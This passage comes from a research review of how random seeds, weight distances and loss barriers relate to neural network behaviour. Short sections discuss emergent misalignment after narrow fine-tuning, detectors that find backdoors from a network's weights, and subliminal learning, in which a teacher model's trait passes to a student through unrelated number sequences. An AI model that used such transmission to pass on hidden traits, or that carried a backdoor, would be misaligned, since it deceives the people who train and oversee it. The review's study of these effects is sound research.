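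The experimenters used two larger groups built in the same way. S₅ consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. A₅ × Z₂ combines the 60 "even" reorderings with an independent on-off switch, so it also has 120 elements. The two group operations give the same result for 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs, or 55%. They trained networks with one hidden layer on all 7,920 pairs at every step, so the initial weights were the only source of randomness.

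The experimenters repeated this with 100 seeds, then trained 10,000 networks on a smaller version with 24 elements in each group. They tested which operation each network followed on the pairs it had never seen.

| Groups | Networks | Learned the S operation | Learned the A × Z₂ operation | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ and A₅ × Z₂ | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
| S₄ and A₄ × Z₂ | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

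The most common outcome was that a network learned neither of the two rules the experimenters had in mind. These networks fitted the training pairs perfectly but gave a variety of answers on other pairs, and most did not simply mix the two operations. They could still find a pattern, because networks trained on a random 60% of the pairs where the operations agree always learned to answer the remaining 40% correctly.

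With only 100 networks, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. In the larger experiment, about 13 times as many networks learned S₄ as A₄ × Z₂, which is a clear preference. An even split would have been surprising, because no swap of weights turns one group's operation into the other's.

The experimenters suspected that networks prefer the simpler operation, but found no measure of simplicity that reliably predicted the result. Networks that learned S₄ tended to have smaller weights and a lower training loss than those that learned A₄ × Z₂, but so did many networks that learned neither. Other pairs of groups produced no split. For one pair, networks learned only the operation in which the order of the two elements does not matter, and for another they never learned either operation.

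### When the outcome becomes fixed

Nothing random happened after the start of these runs, so the initial weights determined the outcome. But a tiny change to those weights might still have led to a different outcome.

To find out when the outcome became robust, the experimenters saved copies of a network at regular intervals, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and continued training. If the noisy copies ended up with different operations, the outcome was still open at that point. They found that the outcome became robust some time after the start but well before it showed in the network's answers on unseen pairs. In one run, the network began to move towards A₅ × Z₂ after about 600 passes through the data, and noise had a larger effect around that time. The network then returned to S₅.

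Sharma and colleagues found that the order of hidden units also seems to become fixed early. In the group experiment, though, the choice that became fixed affects the outputs. Testing the outputs partway through training could therefore miss a difference that would appear with further training.

A network that has learned an operation can lose it during further training. In one experiment, networks first learned S₅ from a random sample of all its pairs, including some where the two operations disagree. They then trained only on pairs where the operations agree. About 7% partly lost the S₅ operation while still answering every training pair correctly, and a few of them later recovered it. With the groups exchanged, 8% lost the operation they had learned. The experimenters kept the size of the training steps constant and thought the effect would probably have been weaker if the steps had shrunk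 over time, as is common in training.

### Sources of randomness other than initial weights

The order of the data may be enough to produce a split. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. They fine-tuned one of these, a vision transformer pretrained on images and their captions, on pairs of squiggles with five seeds, then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

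Four of the five networks answered nearly all the new pictures correctly, and the fifth did much worse on all three kinds of new picture. A convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters also split by seed, with three seeds scoring above 80% and two scoring substantially lower. No other combination of network and training set showed a gap between seeds on all three kinds.

Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the gap to the way training grouped the examples into batches, because every run started from the same pretrained weights. However, they also added a new classifier layer to each network. If that layer started from random weights, those weights varied between runs too. Five runs are also too few to estimate precisely how common the failure is, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

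A more systematic comparison suggests that the source of the randomness hardly matters after long training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained networks to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using separate seeds for the initial weights, the order of the examples and the random changes made to each training image. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.160 percentage points when all three seeds varied and 0.158 when only the initial weights varied.

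Jordan trained pairs of networks that were identical except that one initial weight was 0.1% larger in one of them. After 128 passes over the training data, the two networks in a pair disagreed on 5.14% of the test images on average, almost as many as networks with entirely different seeds (5.19%).

The source of randomness mattered more in short runs. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.45 points with all three seeds varying and 0.38 with only the initial weights varying. Fine-tuning is often short (McCoy and colleagues used three passes), so the results for long runs may not apply to it. Those results also concern overall accuracy and disagreement, so they do not show that every source of randomness is equally likely to change which feature a network relies on.

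### How much seed variation is sampling noise?

Two networks can score differently on a test set even if they are equally accurate over all images of the same kind. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on its 10,000 test images. The average was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%.

To see whether these seeds were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their high scores on the first half were almost entirely luck.

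Different runs make errors on different images. Only 36% of the networks classified one test image correctly, so each new run was like a toss of a biased coin for that image. If the tosses for different images were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points in test accuracy. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points.

Jordan derived a way to estimate how much of the variation is genuine. Let pᵢ be the proportion of runs that get test image i wrong, and let n be the number of test images. The estimated variance in true accuracy is:

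σ² = n/(n − 1) · [variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The sum gives the variance that independent errors would produce, and any variance beyond that is evidence of a real difference between runs. For the CIFAR-10 networks, σ was only 0.033 points, so small differences between seeds on an ordinary test set are poor evidence that one network is better than another.

Networks with equal accuracy can still behave differently. The networks that disagreed on about 5% of the images had nearly the same true accuracy because each was right on about as many of those images as the others were. An average score can't reveal such differences, whether or not they follow a pattern.

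### What happens on unfamiliar images

Jordan found much more genuine variation when the test images differed from the training images. The table gives the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds.

| Test images | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new collection meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
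| ObjectNet, with familiar objects in varied settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

These differences are real but small. Jordan estimates that, on sketches, a set of 50 networks will typically contain two whose true accuracy differs by more than one point. The BERT models differed by tens of points. HANS contains sentences for which the shortcut and the correct rule give opposite answers, whereas two features of an unfamiliar image don't necessarily suggest different labels.

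No seed seemed better in general, either. A network's accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to its accuracy on ObjectNet. It was more closely related to accuracy on ImageNet-R, probably because both sets contain sketches, but one score still explained only 14% of the variation in the other.

Jordan does not claim to know why unfamiliar data bring out these differences. One explanation, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for a simpler model, is that behaviour on inputs outside the range of the training data depends more on the initial weights. In the simplest case, if an input is always zero during training, the weights attached to it have zero gradient and keep their random starting values. Those weights then affect the output when the input is not zero.

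In a theoretical study, D'Amour and colleagues analysed very wide networks with random first-layer weights that stay fixed during training. Two such networks with different random starts have the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, can triple its error while barely affecting the other. This shift is chosen using knowledge of the network's weights, so the result does not show that natural changes in the data have effects as large.

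Claims about how seeds affect a small part of a test set need the same check for noise. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten skin-condition classifiers, whose accuracy seemed to vary more for some skin types than overall. They then shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation would arise by chance. Chance could explain the result for three of the four types they examined. For the fourth, that much variation would arise by chance 3% of the time, which is weak evidence given four comparisons.

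Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a much larger effect with a different measure. They used a program that tries to prove that changing an image by less than a set amount can't alter a network's answer. Across ten networks that recognized handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The program found proofs for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks.

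Le and Cao doubt that sampling noise explains such a large spread, and their results for digits support them. When they split the 100 images into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation above 0.96. The evidence is weaker for their second task, recognizing frost in pictures of Mars, where the spread was smaller and the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The program also stopped after five minutes per image, so a network may be robust even where the program found no proof.

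### What this means for current language models

The BERT results are a reason to expect differences between seeds in current, much larger language models, but they do not show how large those differences would be. BERT chose from a short list of answers after one round of fine-tuning, whereas current models write free text and usually go through several further stages of training. More varied training data may determine behaviour that depended on the seed in BERT, while each additional stage may introduce new behaviour that depends on the seed. The experiment with five pretraining runs shows that the seed can matter at more than one stage.

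Seed dependence is relevant to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning datasets are usually much smaller than pretraining datasets, and they may not determine whether a model learns a narrow habit or a broad one. If so, two runs on the same examples with different seeds could generalize differently. The experiments with BERT make this plausible, but they measured reliance on shortcuts and stereotypes, which may not vary with the seed in the same way as harmful behaviour.

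If one model fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaves more often than one fine-tuned on safe code, the cause could be the data or the random seed. If each fine-tuning were repeated with several seeds, differences between runs on the same data would show the effect of the seed, and a consistent difference between the two sets of runs would show the effect of the data.

The five pretrained BERT models differed only in their seeds, but their overall scores on a test of social stereotypes covered a range of 3.35 points. This was more than the spread among the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result from a single model applies to that model and not to its architecture or training method.

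The data and training settings can also change how much the seed matters. In Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, either removing 80% of the training images or turning off the random alterations to images lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. But the variance between seeds was 3.5 times as large without the alterations as it was with fewer images. Doubling the learning rate from its best value increased the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold. A measurement of seed variation therefore applies to a particular combination of data and settings, and the same model could vary more or less under a different fine-tuning schedule.

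## What can a comparison of weights reveal about behaviour?

Two networks with very different weights can behave identically, and two with similar weights can give opposite answers. Suppose that a network has two inputs, A and B, and two linear hidden units, which pass on their weighted sums unchanged. Unit 1 reads feature A, with incoming weights (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 1. Unit 2 is idle, with every weight at zero. The network's output is therefore A. Listing each unit's incoming weights and then its outgoing weight gives:

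(1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

If unit 2 takes over from unit 1, the list becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Four numbers change by 1 each, so the weights move a distance of √4 = 2, but the output is still A for every input. If unit 1 reads feature B instead, the list becomes (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Two numbers change by 1 each, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41, but the output is now B, which reverses the answer wherever A and B differ.

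Unit matching ranks these two distances correctly, because swapping the units back reduces the first to 0, while no reordering brings the second below 1.41. But matching does not undo rescaling. If unit 1's incoming weights grow to (10, 0) and its outgoing weight shrinks to 0.1, the output is still A, but the weights have moved by 9.04, and reordering can't reduce that distance.

The loss barrier can mislead as well. Let A and B both equal the correct answer, +1 or −1, in every training example. Halfway between the original network and the one where unit 2 reads A in place of unit 1, each unit has incoming weights (½, 0) and an outgoing weight of ½. Each contributes A/4, so the output is half as large as it should be, and the loss rises to ½(1 − ½)² = 0.125. Halfway between the network that reads A and the one that reads B, unit 1 outputs (A + B)/2. There is no barrier because this is correct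 for every training example.

| Change to the original network | Distance | Distance after matching | Barrier | Barrier after matching | Output for A = +1, B = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 takes over the job | 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | +1 |
| Unit 1 is rescaled | 9.04 | 9.04 | 2.05 | 2.05 | +1 |
| Unit 1 reads B | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The only change that affects behaviour has the shortest distance before matching and no barrier at all.

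### Fifty networks with different weights and similar answers

Trained networks can also have very different weights and still give nearly the same answers. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers on a problem about elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Each network had to distinguish curves of rank 0, which have finitely many solutions in fractions, from curves of rank 1, which have infinitely many. Its input was 128 numbers that come from counting a curve's solutions in modular arithmetic. Each network had about 500,000 weights, and only the random seed differed between training runs.

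Konda tested 21 points on the straight line between the weights of each pair of networks, 1,225 pairs in all, and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 and averaged 0.556. The lowest accuracy on a line was therefore about 44% on average, in a task where guessing scores about 50%. The lowest on any line was 11%, which means the interpolated network was reversing most of the answers.

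Even so, any two of the trained networks agreed on an average of 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. Part of this agreement follows from their accuracy. Each network was wrong about roughly 0.9% of the curves, so two networks could disagree on at most 1.8%. They disagreed on 0.8%, so each pair shared more than half of its errors, whereas independent errors would rarely have coincided.

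All 50 networks also shared a pattern in their first layer, which weighted the prime-numbered positions in the list of 128 numbers at least twice as heavily, on average, as the other positions. The values at the other positions follow from those at the prime-numbered ones.

Konda concludes that the networks are effectively computing the same function, but the test supports this only for curves like those in training. The test curves came from the same database and size range as the training curves, and about 60% of them had a counterpart in the training set with identical input numbers and the same rank. In the one network Konda checked, accuracy was almost as high on the remaining curves, so memorization does not explain the agreement. However, the test included no inputs chosen to distinguish between rules that agree on ordinary curves, so it cannot show that the networks would behave alike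 on other inputs. Similarly, BERT models that behaved almost identically on ordinary sentences differed greatly on HANS.

Konda did not match the units before measuring the barriers. Relabelling and the other symmetries of transformers may plausibly explain the barriers, but the experiment does not show how much of each barrier these symmetries account for.

### When weights predicted which shortcut a model used

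In an earlier study, by contrast, weights did predict behaviour off-distribution. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, reused the 100 fine-tuned BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had tested on HANS. They measured the loss on ordinary sentences along the straight line between every pair of models, to see whether the results could predict the models' performance on HANS.

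They found the usual barrier too crude for this, because it compares the loss along the line only with the losses at the two ends. Suppose that the loss is 0.5 at one end, falls to 0.3, rises to 0.5 in the middle, falls to 0.3 again and ends at 0.5. The barrier between the ends is zero, although there is a hump between the two low points. The researchers therefore defined the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any part of the line:

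CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max of B(θ, θ′) over all points θ and θ′ on the line from θ₁ to θ₂

In this example, the convexity gap is 0.2. A large gap suggests that two models lie in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

A clustering program divided the models into groups of 88 and 12 based on their convexity gaps. It did not use the HANS scores, but the groups' accuracy differed much more on HANS than on ordinary sentences. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets. The HANS figures are for pairs in which both sentences contain the same words but the first does not entail the second.

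| Group | Ordinary sentences | HANS, same words |
|---|---|---|
| 88 models | 84.4% (0.2) | 30.1% (11.0) |
| 12 models | 83.9% (0.2) | 9.6% (3.3) |

The models in the smaller group largely ignored word order and answered "entails" when the words matched. Those in the larger group relied more on syntax but tended to use a different shortcut, answering "entails" when the second sentence was a complete grammatical part of the first. Models in the larger group that lay close to the boundary between the groups behaved a little more like those in the smaller one.

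Euclidean distance between the weights, calculated without running the models, also produced clear groups that predicted the HANS scores. The ordinary barrier correlated less strongly with HANS accuracy (−0.49) than the convexity gap did (−0.65), even when the gap was calculated with half the usual number of test sentences.

Two further tasks gave weaker support. In the first, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, 100 BERT models again formed two groups, but the groups' average scores on deliberately misleading questions were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. The groups differed more clearly on ordinary questions. In the second, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, one model out of 48 stood apart from the rest and did better on sentences from new sources, but one model is little evidence of a pattern.

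The groups don't appear in all fine-tuned language models either. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Training BERT's new classifier layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole model also made the groups largely disappear. These 2022 results, about models from 2018 and 2019, show that weights can predict a shortcut in some circumstances.

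### Networks built to use different cues

The BERT models differed by chance, so the researchers had to discover what separated them. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained networks to use different cues. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with its position indicating the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while networks trained on the original photographs ignored it.

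In "Mechanistic Mode Connectivity", two networks are mechanistically similar if both are invariant to the same changes in the input. If moving a box in the image raises one network's loss but not the other's, the two are dissimilar. This is close to comparing which features the networks rely on, but it considers only whether the loss rises, not how much the output changes.

There was a large barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network, and it remained after activation matching. The researchers conjectured that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no symmetry of the architecture can remove the barrier between them. They proved a version of this for a simple network with one hidden layer. However, their two kinds of network had trained on different images, so the comparison does not show that a barrier between networks trained from different seeds would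 also indicate mechanistic dissimilarity.

In a second test, they took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned networks usually stayed linearly connected to the originals and still followed the box when it was put back. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the fine-tuned networks and the originals, and the fine-tuned networks stopped depending on the box.

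The researchers then tried to produce this change deliberately. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two penalties to the loss. The first requires a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, and the second requires the network's internal responses to each class to be similar with and without the box. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. The box appeared in 60% of the original networks' training images, and both methods used 2,500 photographs without it.

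| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box unchanged, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it follows the box. The two methods perform almost equally well on photographs without a box, although one network follows the box when one is present and the other ignores it.

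The method was less successful on photographs in 100 classes. When 90% of the original training images had a box, networks given connectivity-based fine-tuning still followed the box 46% of the time after the photograph changed. The second penalty also acts directly against reliance on the box, so the result is not a clean test of the conjecture. Removing either penalty stopped the method from working as intended, so requiring a barrier was not enough to select the desired cue.

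### Why a shared starting point matters

The elliptic-curve networks started from separate random weights, whereas the BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Each hidden unit of BERT takes on a role during pretraining, and a short period of fine-tuning is unlikely to make units exchange roles. When Juneja and colleagues applied a matching algorithm to pairs of fine-tuned models, the best order it found was the one the units already had.

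Relabelling therefore contributes little or nothing to the distance between two such models, and more of the distance can come from differences in what they learned. When models have separate random starts, the distance between them can vary much less with behaviour. If two lists of weights a and b each have Euclidean length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2a·b. For lists of many independent random numbers centred on zero, a·b is close to zero, so almost every pair is about √2 apart. Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, identifies this as a general obstacle to interpreting distances between networks. Training changes the lists, but it does not put the units of separate runs in the same order.

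The two studies also differed in task, architecture and type of test, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting point. A more controlled experiment started from identical weights and introduced a single difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network up to a chosen moment.
2. Copy it and slightly change the weights of one copy.
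3. Train both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order, with all other sources of randomness held fixed.
4. Measure the distance and the barrier between the finished networks.

The first experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

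Both copies began with the same units in the same order, but the researchers tried weight matching in case the units had since changed places. It did not reduce the barriers at all. They take this as evidence that the copies had learned different functions, because matching usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks trained from different starting weights. They accept that a better algorithm might find an order that theirs missed.

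Two runs that share a starting point may therefore end in different basins. Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two of the five language tasks tested with BERT, models fine-tuned from the final pretraining checkpoint had larger barriers than those fine-tuned from earlier checkpoints. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a text-generating language model, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

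Euclidean distance predicted the behaviour of one set of BERT models, but it is not always a reliable measure, even for models with a common start. In these experiments, image networks that were further apart had larger barriers between them. Fine-tuned language models showed little or no relationship between distance and barrier, although both copies in each pair had started from the same pretrained weights.

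### Does a barrier mean that two networks behave differently?

If the list of symmetries is complete and a barrier between the networks remains whichever symmetry is applied, their outputs must differ on some input.

In practice, researchers can only show that a barrier remained after a particular search. The search may have missed an order of the hidden units that removes the barrier, as happened with deep networks whose units Entezari and colleagues had shuffled themselves.

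Even a proven difference may be small. Jordan's pairs of networks with almost identical starting weights disagreed on some test images but need not have relied on different cues. Lubana and colleagues go further and conjecture that the networks must be invariant to different changes in the input. This is hard to reconcile with results from some ordinary image classifiers. ResNets of standard width keep substantial barriers after matching, yet all ten ResNet20 runs in the study by Scimeca and colleagues had much the same preference for colour. These results come from different experiments and depend on imperfect matching, so they do not refute the conjecture.

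The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence. The small network at the start of this section has no barrier between reading A and reading B. Lubana and colleagues recognize this exception for linear networks and do not claim that linearly connected networks must use the same features. They suggest that a straight line can join networks that use different features without crossing a barrier only if those features are about equally complex. If so, a barrier would be more likely between a network that uses colour and one that uses shape than between two networks that use different colour channels.

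The BERT models' scores on HANS also varied considerably within a basin, with a standard deviation of 11 points in the larger group. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal responses to the same images.

Curved paths reveal even less about behaviour. Lubana and colleagues show that in a sufficiently large network, a continuous path of low training loss joins any two solutions, whatever features they use. They easily found simple curves between networks that relied on the box and networks that ignored it. Juneja and colleagues joined BERT models from the two groups by a path along which the ordinary loss barely changed but performance on HANS got worse.

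Low-loss paths also exist between networks that are not classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found such paths between two independently trained networks that generate pictures of flowers, and between two that match photographs with captions, without first matching their units. Their algorithm moves the first network's weights towards the second's, a few layers at a time, and retrains after each step to bring the loss back down. Because retraining can take the path around a barrier, success shows that the low-loss region is connected, but not whether the two networks would behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

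### Programs that predict behaviour from weights

Distance and barriers each summarise the comparison of two networks in a single number. A more flexible approach is to train a program to predict a property of a network from its weights. Each training example is a whole network paired with a measurement, such as its test accuracy. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that predict accuracy, training settings and the gap between a network's accuracy on training data and on new data.

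Networks trained from different seeds pose the same problem here as they do for measuring distance. If a program predicts accuracy from a plain list of weights, reordering the hidden units changes its input but not the correct prediction. Schürholt examined this with collections of image classifiers that differed only in seed. One test fitted a simple accuracy predictor to networks whose units had been matched, then varied the order of the units in the test networks. Other tests examined how distance relates to behaviour and the effect of averaging weights. Relabelling and the other complications of weight space could make the results no better than random, and Schürholt advises against working directly with raw weights.

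One solution is to calculate something from each unit separately and add up the results, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In the small linear network, multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and adding over the units gives:

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂

This sum is (1, 0) for the original network. It stays (1, 0) when unit 2, rather than unit 1, reads A, and when unit 1 has incoming weights of (10, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.1. It becomes (0, 1) when unit 1 reads B. In these examples, the sum changes only when the network's behaviour does, because the sum fully determines a linear network's output. Nonlinear networks have no such simple formula, so the program has to learn which calculations are useful.

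Han and colleagues describe several ways to build this idea into larger programs:

- Some programs use summary statistics of each layer's weights, which stay the same when the units change places but discard information about which unit connects to which.
- Others train on many reordered copies of each network, so that they learn to give the same prediction for all of them.
- Equivariant programs have an architecture in which reordering the input network's units merely reorders the intermediate results, and a final sum or average removes the order.
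- Graph-based programs treat hidden units as points and weights as the connections between them, so the units have no order to begin with. Some versions also allow for rescaling.
- Probing programs do not read the weights at all. They give the network a set of inputs and use its outputs, which automatically ignores every function-preserving symmetry.

Probing tests behaviour, so it can distinguish a network that uses feature A from one that uses feature B only if the two features differ on some of the chosen inputs.

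To predict behaviour from weights, a program must recognize relabelled networks as equivalent, but that is not enough. Most of the properties that Han and colleagues list concern performance on familiar data, where networks that use different features can score equally well. A program trained to predict ordinary accuracy therefore need not learn to distinguish a network that relies on colour from one that relies on shape. To learn that distinction, it would need many example networks already tested to show which feature they use. Han and colleagues also note that the field lacks standard benchmarks and that programs often transfer poorly to networks of a different size or design.

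Some hidden behaviour may be detectable. Schürholt reports that another research group extended his method to find backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers need examples of networks with backdoors to train such a detector, and they can create these deliberately. Examples of a proxy goal that no one has yet identified are harder to assemble.

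Researchers can also compare the weights of a single unit with a known calculation. In one of the elliptic-curve networks, Konda found that 20 of the 512 hidden units in the last layer were enough to separate the two kinds of curve almost perfectly. The most informative unit's weights for the prime positions closely followed a formula from number theory, log p/(p · log B), where p is the prime and B is the upper limit on the primes used. The correlation was 0.952. The match revealed what the unit was doing because mathematicians already used the formula to estimate a curve's rank and Konda knew to compare the weights with it.

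## Can a difference that leaves behaviour unchanged matter later?

Two networks can differ by more than a relabelling and still give the same answer to every possible input. The best-studied case is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, so when p is 7, 5 + 4 = 2.

### The same sums on different circles

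*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes how small transformers learn this task. The network places each number t on a circle, at the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)). The whole number k is the frequency. When k is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and when k is 2, they are two places apart. The network then multiplies the coordinates of a and b and combines the products, using identities such as:

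cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This gives the position of the sum on the circle. Each possible answer c gets a score according to how close it lies to that position:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

If p is prime, only the correct answer scores 1. The table gives the scores for 2 + 3 on a clock with seven numbers, for one network that uses frequency 1 and another that uses frequency 2.

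| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 |

Both networks choose 5 and also get the other 48 sums right. On a larger clock, a single frequency gives the right answer only a small lead. When p is 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because an answer that is close to correct on one circle is usually far off on another.

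The 2023 study found the same algorithm in all five seeds, but the frequencies differed from seed to seed. The frequencies also varied between six newly trained networks in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026).

There are only 113² = 12,769 possible sums on this clock. Once two networks answer all of them correctly, no test of their answers can tell the networks apart. In the experiment with two group operations, by contrast, training left out the pairs on which the operations disagreed, so those pairs could serve as a test.

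The two networks still differ in their scores. In the table, the second choices are 4 and 6 for one network and 1 and 2 for the other. A relabelling would have preserved every score, so these networks differ by more than the order of their units. Some interventions would also affect them differently. For example, removing frequency 1 would leave the first network unable to add but would not affect the second. In the 2023 study, removing all of a network's main frequencies reduced its performance to below chance, whereas removing everything else improved it.

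### Which frequencies survive

No frequency has an advantage in principle. Multiplying every number on the clock by the same nonzero number u keeps the sums correct, because ua + ub = u(a + b), but turns one frequency into another. If the starting weights are drawn the same way for every number and training covers every sum, the symmetry argument for equally predictive features applies, and each frequency is equally likely to survive. Training on a random sample of the sums may favour some frequencies, but none is favoured on average over all such samples.

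Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tracked the strength of every frequency in the weights that represent the input numbers. All the frequencies are present at the start, and most fade during training. Those that start out stronger, or grow faster in the first few steps, are more likely to survive. Neither initial strength nor early growth determines the outcome, and some frequencies that start out strong still disappear. More frequencies survive when the network uses more numbers to represent each input.

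*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses this competition inside a single hidden unit. With small starting weights and a simplified activation function, the units develop independently, and each ends up with one frequency. Which one depends on each frequency's initial strength and on how well its phase in the incoming weights fits its phase in the outgoing weights. As in the diagonal networks with several layers, training enlarges a small initial advantage.

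### Averaging exposes the order of the units

Averaging the weights of two networks whose units are in different orders can destroy everything they have learned. Consider a network that computes exclusive-or with two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂

A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so the two networks agree on every input. Averaging their weights combines each 1 with a −1, so the averaged network's incoming weights are all 0, and it outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead would have given the same output as either network.

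Unit matching can prevent this, and so can averaging only networks that share a starting point, but either approach can work where the other fails. Sharma and colleagues found training settings under which copies of one starting network remained linearly connected, but matching failed for independently started networks. Under other settings, the copies did not remain linearly connected, but matching succeeded.

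### Further training from equivalent weights

Two networks that differ only in how their hidden units are labelled still behave identically after further training on the same batches, because each training step preserves the relabelling. This holds only if anything attached to particular units is reordered too, such as the running averages that some optimizers store for each weight, or a map of which weights to prune.

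Rescaling also preserves every output, but it can change what a network learns next. Suppose that unit 1 receives only feature A and unit 2 receives only feature B, so that the output is v₁w₁A + v₂w₂B. Two networks have these weights:

| | Unit 1 (w₁, v₁) | Unit 2 (w₂, v₂) | Output for A = +1, B = −1 | Same input after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 10, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0 | +1.92 |
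| Network 2 | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 | 0 | −1.92 |

Both networks compute A + B for every input, and both then train on the same new examples, in which A and B are always equal and the correct output is 4 when they are +1 and −4 when they are −1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the product vw grows at a rate proportional to v² + w², which is initially 100.01 for the unbalanced unit and 2 for the balanced one. The unbalanced unit's product therefore changes much more, ending at about 2.96, while the balanced unit's ends at about 1.04. Both networks fit the new examples perfectly, but they now give opposite answers when A and B disagree. No one could have predicted this from their outputs before the new training, because those outputs were identical.

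Ordinary training tends to keep incoming and outgoing weights balanced, so such a large imbalance is artificial. *Position* (2024) makes the same general point about language models. It describes an experiment that placed a small transformer inside a larger one without changing what it computed. Ordinary training of the larger model led to a different solution with the same pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning, the two solutions differed in accuracy by 10%. Models with equal loss can still give different outputs, so this is weaker evidence than the example with exactly equivalent networks.

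### Why a shared start can transmit a trait

In subliminal learning, described by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data unrelated to the trait. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reproduced the effect with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave a teacher a preference for cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

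The standard explanation depends on a shared start. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student is still at θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One gradient step of size η towards closing that gap changes the student's weights by:

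δ = ηJᵀJΔ

Comparing the directions of the two changes gives:

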